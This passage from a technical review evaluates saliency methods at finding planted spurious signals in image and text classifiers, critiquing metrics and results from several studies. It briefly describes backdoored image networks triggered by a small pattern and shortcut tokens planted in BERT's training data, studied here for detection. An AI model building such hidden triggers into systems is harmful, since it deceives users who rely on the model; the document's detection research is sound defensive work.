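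Competition may still be useful. Gupta and Arora argue on theoretical grounds that it should keep much of the map in a trained network, where the predicted class's score is often two to four times as high as the other classes' scores. They judged the maps to be about as good as those from gradient times input. But the blank maps after randomization are not evidence that the method is faithful.

### What a result is worth

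Both sides accept the principle behind the test. Binder and colleagues write that changing a network's weights should change its behaviour and therefore its explanations, and that the test is suitable for detecting whether randomization has any effect. Despite the objections to the test, a method whose maps really don't depend on the weights cannot help anyone debug a model.

Deciding what counts as an effect is harder. Hedström and colleagues write that every method they tested passes, because every map changed to some degree. By that standard, almost no method would fail. Even SplitLRP would pass, although its pixel ranking stayed practically the same when Zimmermann and Loho randomized the last three layers of VGG-16.

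The control that Lucatelli and colleagues used for weather forecasts is a better guide, because it uses the similarity between the maps of two random networks as a baseline. They also used a paired statistical test to check whether the differences could be due to chance. To test whether a method ignores only the upper layers, researchers would have to run the same comparison with only those layers randomized.

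The size of the change is a poor way to rank methods that pass, because the ranking depends on how the change is measured. Angelakis compared six methods on 28 images after fully randomizing the model's weights. Integrated Gradients changed the most by cosine similarity, while RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect, hardly changed (0.999). RISE changed the most by the overlap between the highest-scoring tenths of the maps (0.096), and Integrated Gradients came fifth (0.225). Angelakis writes that Integrated Gradients was the most sensitive on every measure, but the overlap figures contradict this.

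Some researchers now claim less for the test. Zimmermann and Loho, for example, cite the critique by Binder and colleagues and use randomization only as a complement to other tests. That seems right, because a pass rules out one serious defect but doesn't show whether the highlighted pixels are the ones the network relies on. To check that, researchers need a network for which they already know which pixels it relies on.

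## Experiments that plant a spurious signal in images

Researchers can plant a spurious signal in the training images of one class. If the network learns to rely on the signal, a correct saliency map has to mark it, and anyone can check whether it does. In the first large experiment of this kind, most saliency methods did well. They did much worse in a later experiment on signals that the user doesn't know to look for, though some of its numbers are weaker evidence than they seem.

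### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In their 2020 debugging tests, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird in a training set onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a picture of a bamboo forest. They then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When they showed it backgrounds without animals, it told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

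They compared maps from 15 methods with two ground-truth masks on 190 images. The strict mask gives the whole background a high score and the animal a score of zero. This standard is demanding because the network may use only a few bamboo stems. The relaxed mask is therefore the strict mask multiplied by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. The table gives the average SSIM for nine of the methods.

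| Method | Strict mask | Relaxed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.063 | 0.89 |

All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the relaxed mask, and 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the strict one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps identify the background.

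The two outliers on the strict mask scored highest on the relaxed one. Squared SmoothGrad squares the saliency scores, and VarGrad takes their variance across noisy copies of the image instead of their average. Both make large scores stand out much more, so their maps are probably a few bright dots on black. Such a map looks nothing like an evenly bright background, but it resembles the relaxed mask, which is also nearly black for these methods. The unusual results probably have more to do with the maps' contrast than with what the methods found.

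Another weakness of the relaxed mask is that it compares a method with itself. A method that marks the edges of bamboo stems in any picture would score well even if the network ignored the bamboo. The scores also come only from a network that relied on the background, with no normal model for comparison.

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) have a better control for whether saliency methods simply respond to contrast. They trained a small network on photographs in which a red patch usually marked the cats and a blue patch the dogs. The network classified 96.5% of test images correctly when the patches followed the same pattern, but only 54% when the colours were random. Four saliency methods, including the gradient and Integrated Gradients, put almost the whole score on a red or blue patch. When the patch was green or cyan, colours that didn't predict either animal, the maps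 spread out and hardly marked it. A green patch has edges just as sharp as a red one, so contrast alone doesn't explain the difference. But they show only four example images and don't measure the effect over a larger set.

### Signals that the user doesn't know about

In all these cases, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagined an engineer who receives a trained network and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag.

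The researchers planted three signals: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The networks had to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a five-step scale, or recognise ten breeds of dog. Each signal appeared with only one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands. They used a six-layer network and a ResNet-50, and trained five models with different random seeds for each condition.

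They confirmed each model's reliance on the signal from its behaviour, without using any maps. Let $x$ be an image without the signal, $x'$ the same image with the signal added, and $j$ the class that the signal accompanied in training. The spurious score is

$$\Pr\big[f(x') = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class. Suppose a model assigns 100 hand X-rays to other age groups, and after someone pastes the tag onto them it calls 90 of them "pre-puberty". Its spurious score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Models in between belong to neither group. This makes the comparison clean, but a real network may well rely on a tag only some of the time.

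The researchers then used SSIM to compare maps in four ways. Here $E_s$ and $E_n$ are the maps for a spurious model and a normal model, and $m$ is the ground-truth mask, which marks only the signal.

| Measure | Maps compared | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (K-SSD) | $E_s(x')$ with $m$ | High |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | $E_s(x)$ with $E_n(x)$ | Low |
| False alarm (FAM) | $E_n(x')$ with $E_s(x')$ | Low |
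| False alarm against the mask (FAM-GT) | $E_n(x')$ with $m$ | Low |

The cause-for-concern measure represents the case where the person checking the model doesn't know about the tag. That person may look only at X-rays without one. If the spurious model's maps of those X-rays look like a normal model's, the person will have no reason to suspect a problem from the maps.

However, the images an engineer inspects may contain a signal the engineer doesn't know about. If every pre-puberty X-ray from a hospital has a tag, the engineer will probably see some tagged images and may notice the highlight in the corner. Adebayo and colleagues describe this possibility, but the cause-for-concern measure covers only images without the signal. User studies can test whether a person would notice the highlight, and in theirs, participants who hadn't been told about the signals did not reliably reject the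 spurious models.

### The results for the hospital tag

These are the average similarities for the hand X-rays with the tag as the planted signal.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

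As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On tagged X-rays, the spurious models' gradient maps were moderately similar to the mask (0.65). The similarity between the spurious and normal models' gradient maps was 0.37 on untagged X-rays and 0.51 on tagged ones.

Adding the tag therefore made the two kinds of model look more alike, even though the tag is where they differ. This is probably because the gradient maps of both kinds respond to a sharp white shape. For guided backpropagation, the similarity fell from 0.75 to 0.68, as it should.

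Guided backpropagation also had the best score for a known signal (0.81), even though it failed the weight randomization test. It probably scored well because it marks sharp edges, including the tag's, in any network. Its maps of normal models also matched the mask better than any other method's (0.61), and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that it is more prone to false alarms.

A more useful measure is how much better the spurious models' maps fit the mask than the normal models' maps do. The difference is 0.09 for the gradient, 0.13 for SmoothGrad, 0.20 for guided backpropagation and 0.21 for Integrated Gradients, so the last two methods do about equally well. On the dog photographs the differences nearly disappear, and for the gradient the normal models' maps fit the mask better (0.76) than the spurious models' maps (0.71). Such a score cannot be used to tell which of two networks relies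 on the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues take the last row of the table as a sign that the maps mark the tag even when the model ignores it, but SSIM can't really establish this. The mask is black except for a small tag, and two black windows have an SSIM of 1. If the tag affects 5% of the windows, a completely black map scores about 0.95. A normal model's map could therefore reach 0.56 because much of it is dark, without marking the tag. The share of the map's total score that falls on the tag would be a better measure.

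### Why blur is harder

When the spurious signal was blur, the maps did badly even for someone who knew about the blur. On the hand X-rays, similarity to the mask was 0.21 for the gradient, 0.20 for SmoothGrad, 0.19 for Integrated Gradients and 0.13 for guided backpropagation. Scores on the dog photographs were somewhat higher, from 0.29 to 0.35.

A blurred background has no outline or obvious place for a saliency map to mark. The mask covers the whole background, but the network may recognise the blur from only a few spots. Guided backpropagation follows edges, and blurring removes them, which may be why it did worst on the hands. Integrated Gradients used a black baseline in these experiments, so it can give hardly any attribution to the nearly black background of an X-ray. Photographs of dogs have brighter and more varied backgrounds, which fits their higher scores.

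There is some reason for caution about these figures, because another table in the paper's appendix gives the same four methods scores of 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92 on the blurred hand X-rays. That table is probably left over from an earlier draft, since the text agrees with the low figures, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Adebayo and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues had also found saliency methods ineffective for signals that people can't easily see.

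Even when a saliency map highlights the right area, it doesn't show what the network detected there. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an online demonstration from 2022, includes a cat-and-dog classifier that relies on the colour of the animal. The classifier's maps highlight the face and body, as a viewer would hope, so they could make someone more confident in a bad model.

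### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. One was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. For the hand images, the concepts were parts such as the wrist and certain finger joints, in images that a radiologist had annotated. When the researchers tested the spurious signals as concepts, TCAV detected the model's reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on blur. It was also less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps.

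Unless someone thought to test the tag, the concept scores did not reveal the spurious signal. A statistical test found no significant difference between the spurious model's scores for the ordinary concepts and the normal model's, though this does not show that the scores were the same. Software that cuts images into segments and treats each as a possible concept picked out the tag in only 25% of the examples, and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

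The other kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test image, a spurious model's ranking had more tagged training images at the top. To find the spurious signal this way, the user has to pick a tagged image and notice what the top results share. A common quality score, the percentage of top-ranked images from the correct class, was higher for spurious models than for normal ones, which could create false confidence.

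### How different are two normal models?

The case against using saliency maps to detect unknown signals depends heavily on the cause-for-concern measure. Guided backpropagation scored 0.75, which is close to high similarity, so its maps of untagged X-rays do seem to give little warning. But the gradient scored 0.37, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. Taken at face value, this means the gradient maps of spurious and normal models looked quite different, which is what an engineer would want.

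Those differences may have nothing to do with the tag, because two networks that start from different random weights end up with different weights, and their maps may differ too. Checking this requires the similarity between the maps of two *normal* models with different seeds. If that is also about 0.37, the tag has no visible effect on the maps of untagged images. If it is 0.8, the tag changes those maps a great deal. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models per condition, so they could have made this comparison, but the paper doesn't report it.

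Two sets of experiments give good reason to expect a low number for the gradient. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and computed saliency maps for the same test image. The gradient maps differed noticeably, although neither network had a planted signal. They also cite experiments by Woerl and colleagues in which networks with different starting weights produced different maps.

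SmoothGrad maps were considerably more stable in Ye and Farnia's work. If random variation between models fully explained the gradient's 0.37, SmoothGrad should have scored clearly higher on the X-rays, but it scored 0.39. This is only a hint that the tag changed the maps, because the data and networks in the two studies were too different.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, made the comparison with normal models, though on ImageNet photographs. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks $g_1, \dots, g_{12}$ that differed only in their random seed. For a suspect model $f$ and an image $x$, they calculated an anomaly score:

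$$A(f, x) = \frac{\text{average distance from } E(f,x) \text{ to the maps } E(g_i,x)}{\text{average distance between the maps } E(g_i,x) \text{ and } E(g_j,x),\; i \neq j}$$

A score of about 1 means that the suspect model's map differs from normal maps about as much as they differ from each other. The distance measure was LPIPS, which compares two images by another neural network's responses to them and agrees well with human judgements of similarity. Each model's anomaly score was averaged over 50 ordinary test images, and a method detected a model if its average was higher than every normal model's.

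Four of the suspect models had learned a spurious signal. In 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of their training images, the number of the correct class appeared in the bottom right corner. The 50 test images had no such numbers.

| Method | Spurious models detected |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4 of 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 of 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 |

Integrated Gradients also detected all four with two other versions of the distance. With the same method, the test flagged none of the three models that Denain and Steinhardt had trained without any images of one class, so it wasn't simply oversensitive. At least one common method can therefore produce maps of ordinary images that differ by more than the choice of random seed would explain.

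This counts in favour of saliency maps, but it is of limited help to the engineer with the hand X-rays. She would need a dozen normal models for comparison, and if she had them she could use one of those instead. A high anomaly score also indicates only that something about the model is unusual. She couldn't tell from it whether the cause was a tag, a blurred background or a harmless change in training.

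Denain and Steinhardt also checked whether a spurious model's maps were more unusual on images with the number than on images without it. They measured the probability that a random image with the number has the higher anomaly score, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was between 0.53 and 0.55 for Grad-CAM. It was 0.82, 0.77 and 0.85 for Integrated Gradients on models trained with the number in 10%, 30% and 50% of images, but only 0.42 on the model trained with the number in every image.

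They found this last result surprising. A possible explanation is that a model trained only on images with the number depends on it. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell sharply, so its maps of those images may be just as strange as its maps of images with the number.

### A program that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object more directly to using similarity as the measure, because two maps can look almost the same and still differ in a small, consistent way. They instead train a classifier to classify each map as coming from a spurious or a normal model, and use the classifier's accuracy as the explainer divergence score.

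The idea comes from information theory. If half the maps come from each kind of model, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{spurious}}, P_{\text{normal}})$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of maps. It is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same maps equally often, and 1 if no map could come from both. In practice the classifiers weren't good enough for their loss to be a reliable estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. An accuracy of 0.5 is guessing.

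The images came from two collections of computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They then trained the classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 60. These are the results for Integrated Gradients. The middle column covers images that had no signal and belonged to classes never paired with one.

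| Images and signal | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, unrelated images without the signal | Cause for concern (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.590 | 0.877 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.880 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.828 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.810 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.846 |

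On 3dshapes, the maps of spurious and normal models had an SSIM above 0.8, which counts as high on the 2022 scale, yet the classifier told them apart almost perfectly. High similarity therefore doesn't prove that the maps lack information about the signal. This also undermines part of the argument against guided backpropagation, because maps with its score of 0.75 could still differ in ways that a program would detect.

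This doesn't show that the methods detect *unknown* signals, though the paper's subtitle suggests they do. The classifier was trained on labeled maps from 140 models, half of which relied on the same signal it was tested on. An engineer who had those labels would already know about the signal. It would be much stronger evidence if a classifier trained on maps from models that relied on squares then detected a model that relied on a stripe. Cardozo and colleagues also write that people often can't see the information in the maps, and that the 3dshapes maps of unrelated images contain nothing obvious for a person to use.

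Another of their criticisms of the 2022 measures is only partly fair. Using made-up maps of pure noise, they got a cause-for-concern score of 0.996, while their classifier correctly stayed near chance at 0.512. The constants in the SSIM formula probably explain such a high score for unrelated noise. With the usual constants, unrelated maps with the same average reach 0.996 if their scores vary by only about 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result therefore reflects how the maps were scaled more than the measure that Adebayo and colleagues used. It is still a good reason not to compare SSIM values from different papers.

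### When the signal is missing from the image

A model can make a mistake because a signal is missing. For example, a network that has learned to associate a tag on an X-ray with pre-puberty may misjudge a child's X-ray because the image has no tag. An engineer investigating the error then has only an untagged image to explain.

Some methods can't mark a missing tag even in principle. For example, a model might compute the score $f = 3t + a$, where $t$ is the tag's brightness and $a$ is the evidence from the bones. An untagged X-ray with a black corner might have $t = 0$ and $a = 2$.

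| Method | Score for the tag's position | Score for the bones |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline with $t = 1$, $a = 0$ | −3 | 2 |

The gradient marks the empty corner because a tag there would change the score. The next two methods multiply by zero in that corner, so they show only the bones. With a baseline that contains the tag, Integrated Gradients correctly shows that the tag's absence lowered the score by 3, but only someone who already suspected the tag would choose that baseline.

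The Google PAIR demonstration used real photographs. In one model's training set, every cat had a watermark in the corner, and the trained model classified nearly every cat without a watermark as a dog. The demonstration counted how many of the brightest 0.5% of pixels in a squared gradient map fell inside the watermark's rectangle. For images with a watermark, most of these pixels did. For images without one, the maps marked the corner less clearly, and some missed it.

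When only half the cats in training had watermarks, very few maps of the misclassified cats highlighted the corner. Google PAIR concludes that saliency maps are not very good at highlighting what's missing. It adds that this second model may have misclassified some of these cats because it had learned too little about cats, in which case a map that didn't highlight the corner would be correct.

Birchfield (2026) reports a more favourable result in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a free textbook. The AI model Claude wrote most of the book's text and code. In the experiment, a small network learns to tell cats from cars using photographs in which every car image has a white marker of 5 by 5 pixels in its top left corner. A second network learns from the same photographs without markers. The table shows the accuracy of both networks and how often the highest point of a saliency map lay inside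 the marker's square.

| Network and test images | Accuracy | Peak of gradient map in the square | Peak of Grad-CAM map in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious, with marker | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Spurious, without marker | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |
| Normal, with marker | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal, without marker | 86.5% | Not given | Not given |

On images without the marker, Grad-CAM's peak still fell on the empty corner 92% of the time. Birchfield takes this as a sign that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy of the two methods when the marker is missing. A person might dismiss one such map, but the same blank corner in image after image would be hard to ignore.

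The missing figures in the last row are the control for this claim. The normal network's peaks never fell on the corner even when it contained a bright white square, so they probably rarely fell there when it was empty. But the 92% could also come from maps that are zero everywhere, which Grad-CAM produces when there is no positive evidence. Common software then reports the first pixel as the maximum, and that pixel is in the top left corner, where the marker had been.

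That could easily happen here, since a network that recognises cars by their markers has little positive evidence for a car when there is no marker. The network also reduces each of its last feature maps to a single number, which discards most information about position, so it is hard to see how its output would depend on one particular corner. Repeating the experiment with the marker in the middle of the picture would settle the question.

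Bacha and George (2025) got the opposite result with Grad-CAM in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of every training image of a sheep and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The test images had no squares, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one of these errors, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep. This is a single example, but it shows how an engineer could conclude that the network had looked at the right thing and misjudged it.

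Denain and Steinhardt provide a more systematic case, using models with backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by training a network to give a wrong answer whenever a small pattern appears in the image. On ordinary images, Integrated Gradients detected only one of six such models. When the pattern was in the image, the maps became clearly more unusual, with a probability of at least 0.94 for each of the six. A backdoored network works normally without its pattern, unlike the network that had always seen class numbers, so its maps of ordinary images have little to reveal.

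Bacha and George's solution is to draw the map on the training images instead. They first look for the training images that had the most influence on the error. For a training image and a test image, they calculate how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the loss on each, and compare the two directions:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{train}}),\; \nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{test}})\big)$$

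Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the loss. If $S$ is positive, learning from the training image also helps with the test image, and if $S$ is negative, learning from it hurts. The map is the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image, $\partial S / \partial x_{\text{train}}$. It shows which parts of the training image are responsible for its influence.

For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the maps marked the square rather than the animal. When Bacha and George increased the share of sheep with a square, the network got worse at recognising sheep without one, and the maps gave the square more weight. The user has to start from a mistake but doesn't have to suspect anything beforehand. This requires access to the training images and a test set in which the signal is sometimes missing. In this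 experiment, anyone who had looked through the training images of sheep would have noticed the red squares without a map.

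## Tests with altered labels, simulated reasoning and text

A network that learns from images with a planted signal may still use the original features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this in the 2020 experiment with birds on sky and dogs on bamboo. A network trained on those pictures was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone and on the animals alone. A saliency map that marked the dog could therefore have been correct, although the ground-truth mask gave the dog a score of zero. Cutting the dog out of the picture doesn't show whether the network uses only the background, because the network can recognise the outline of the hole.

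### Labels decided by a coin toss

To make the correct attribution more certain, Zhou and colleagues first make the original features less predictive of the labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random, and the original features don't help predict them.

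They then alter the images to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image in the positive class. A network that classifies nearly all the test images correctly must be using the watermark. With 200 test images, the probability of guessing 190 or more correctly is about $1.5 \times 10^{-44}$.

A network can also use the absence of a watermark. If positive images have one at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, an empty top edge is enough to identify a negative image. The ground-truth mask therefore covers every place where any of the images might have been altered. The measure is the share of the map's total score that falls inside this area $F$:

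$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. Unlike SSIM, this measure gives a map no credit for being mostly dark.

For the main experiment, they collected photographs of easily confused bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. The alterations were a watermark, blurred surroundings, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours and a stripe with noisy pixels. They trained 100 networks with $r = 0.5$, and 70% of these reached accuracy above 95%. On those networks, they tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a version of SHAP closely related to Integrated Gradients.

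SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the total score in the altered area. But this area covered an average of 40% of the image, so a map of random scores would have reached 40%. No method was consistently close to 100%. The maps marked the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

Zhou and colleagues then made the alterations more or less visible without changing their area. For instance, they varied the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP gave larger watermarks a larger share of the score, which is a drawback because people most need help with the signals they would overlook. No other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent trend. Adebayo and colleagues therefore overgeneralized in 2022 when they summarized this work as showing that saliency methods are ineffective for signals people can't easily see.

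Expecting a share of 100% is also a little too strict. High accuracy shows that the altered area decides the class, but the class score can still vary slightly with other pixels. Suppose ten watermark pixels each have a gradient of 1, and 10,000 other pixels each have a gradient of 0.001 or −0.001 at random. Raising all the watermark pixels by 1 changes the score by 10, while randomly raising or lowering each of the others by 1 would typically change it by about 0.1. But the absolute gradients of the other pixels add up to 10, so the watermark gets only half the total, even though its pixels would be a thousand times as bright as the rest and easy to spot on the map. This measure therefore tends to underrate noisy maps.

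When $r$ is above 0.5, the network can use both the bird and the alteration. Zhou and colleagues calculate from the Shapley value that, for a perfect classifier, the altered area should get at least $1.5 - r$ of the total, which is 70% for $r = 0.8$ and 50% for $r = 1$. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, but its shares for the other alterations showed no such trend. The results for $r = 0.5$ are much better evidence, because the bound makes little sense at $r = 1$. There, a network could classify every image by species and ignore the watermark, but the bound would still give the watermark at least half the credit.

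### Seven rules for letters and boxes

A network may also combine several cues. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced a benchmark called SMERF to test saliency methods in such cases. Its images are black 64 by 64 pixel squares with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4). A rule determines each image's label.

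| Setting | When the label is 1 |
|---|---|
| Simple 1 | The large box is present |
| Simple 2 | The letter is B |
| Complex 1 | Both boxes are present |
| Complex 2 | With a small box: if the large box is present. Without one: if the letter is B |
| Complex 3 | With a large box: if the small box is present. Without one: if the letter is B |
| Complex 4 | With a small box: if the letter is B. Without one: if the large box is present |
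| Complex 5 | With a large box: if the letter is B. Without one: if the small box is present |

For each rule, Kim and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and tested it on new images of every combination of objects that the rule covers. Accuracy was at least 90% for each combination and usually close to 100%. Because these images differ only in their objects, they could also check that the right objects changed the prediction. They then tested ten leading saliency methods (15 counting variants). A map passed if more than half its total score fell on the objects that mattered.

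Under the first rule, a map of an image with all three objects should mark only the large box. Averaged over the two simple settings, all the methods except the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation scored above 0.5. One variant of DeepLIFT passed for every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. But adding a letter to the picture reduced the share that went to the large box for every method, even though the network ignored the letter.

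The black background favours methods that multiply by the input, since all of their score has to fall on the objects. The four methods that did badly don't have this advantage. Even a plain copy of an image of the two boxes would pass under the first rule, because 100 of the 116 white pixels (86%) belong to the large box. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result was far below 0.5, even in the simple settings.

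To follow the third complex rule, a network must combine cues. If there is a large box, the small box determines the label; otherwise, the letter does.

| Objects in the image | What the map should mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small box and letter | The letter | Most methods passed |
| Large box and letter | The large box | Every method failed |
| Both boxes and letter | Both boxes | Every method failed |

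Thirteen of the 15 variants scored lowest on the image of a large box with the letter B. Most of them put more of the score on the letter than on the box.

This could partly be a matter of definition. The image's label is 0 with or without the B, so Kim and colleagues count the letter as irrelevant. But without the large box, a B would make the label 1. A method like SHAP averages over images with objects missing, so it should give the letter some credit.

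The exact Shapley values are easy to work out. Let $e$ be the network's output for an empty image, between 0 and 1. The letter's value is $(1-e)/2$ and the large box's is $-(1+e)/2$. By size, the box's share is

$$\frac{(1+e)/2}{(1+e)/2 + (1-e)/2} = \frac{1+e}{2}$$

which is never below one half. So the box should get at least half the score by this definition too, and the different definition doesn't excuse the failures.

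Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT averaged only just above 0.5 across all five complex settings. Only one variant of LRP passed for every combination, and only under the rule that requires both boxes. The example maps from Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule was, so a person who saw only these maps could not have worked out which rule a network had learned.

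### Picking out the images with the signal

Denain and Steinhardt test whether a method can identify which model is unusual, or which images make it behave unusually, so they don't have to decide what a correct map looks like. Integrated Gradients did best at distinguishing the models trained with class numbers from normal ones.

Guided backpropagation was nearly as good as Integrated Gradients at picking out the images that contained a number. The probability that it gave an image with a number a higher anomaly score than an image without one was 0.72, 0.77, 0.80 and 0.69 for models that had seen the number in 10%, 30%, 50% and all of their training images. With 40 images of each kind, any result between 0.4 and 0.6 could be due to chance. All four Grad-CAM results fall in that range, as does the surprisingly low Integrated Gradients result for the model that had seen the number in every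 training image.

Denain and Steinhardt consider their tests easy. Their normal models differ only in the random seed, whereas models in practice also differ in architecture and training. The tests also use images already sorted by whether they contain the number, while a real user would have to think of checking for it. Denain and Steinhardt therefore argue that passing proves little, but failing is strong evidence against a method. This seems right when a person compares maps by eye. It is less certain when a computer does, since the classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained could tell apart maps that looked almost the same.

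### Words planted in text

In text, a saliency map gives a score to each token, which is a word or part of a word. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up tokens in film reviews and in comments from Wikipedia. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
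- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Real models learn similar shortcuts. For example, sentiment classifiers have learned to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review.

Bastings and colleagues added altered texts amounting to 20% of the original data and labeled them according to the shortcut, regardless of their content. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not reveal the label. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. On new texts with the shortcut, both were right at least 99.7% of the time, while networks trained without the shortcut were right 50% of the time.

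The measure is precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that appear at the top of the ranking. For a two-token shortcut, only the top two places count, so precision is 0.5 if just one of the tokens is there. These are the results for SST2, a set of short film reviews.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
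| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The first two rows use the same gradient. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a list, and the researcher has to turn it into one score. Using the list's length (the square root of the sum of squares) worked almost perfectly on BERT, while using its average, as some earlier studies had done, worked badly.

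The best method depends on the network. On BERT, the length of the gradient was clearly best, but on the LSTM it usually found only one token of a pair. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. A good result on the simplest shortcut didn't carry over to harder ones. On the LSTM with the longer IMDB film reviews, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for single tokens but 0.35 for tokens in context.

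The results of Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradient times input did single out the shortcut token in BERT but often got its sign wrong, although they write that the method doesn't work at all for BERT. On SST2, the single shortcut token came first in 29% of texts, and its average rank was 17. When it wasn't first, its average rank must therefore have been about 24, in reviews only about 20 words long. The same calculation for IMDB gives a rank of about 257, in reviews of roughly 240 words. (BERT splits some words, so a review has slightly more tokens than words.) The token was apparently almost always near the top of the ranking or near the bottom, where the most negative scores go. Someone who looked at the strength of the colours and ignored their signs might well have noticed it.

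Small choices greatly affected the results. For single tokens in IMDB reviews on BERT, Integrated Gradients had a precision of 0.99 with BERT's mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding token. Every figure comes from a single trained network, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues ran a related test on attention weights, which some researchers treat as a saliency map. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network's accuracy was above 97%, so it must have been using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but got only 10.3% of the attention on average. This is weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because the network mixes information between neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the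 weight on "beer" may partly reflect the article in front of it.

### Larger language models

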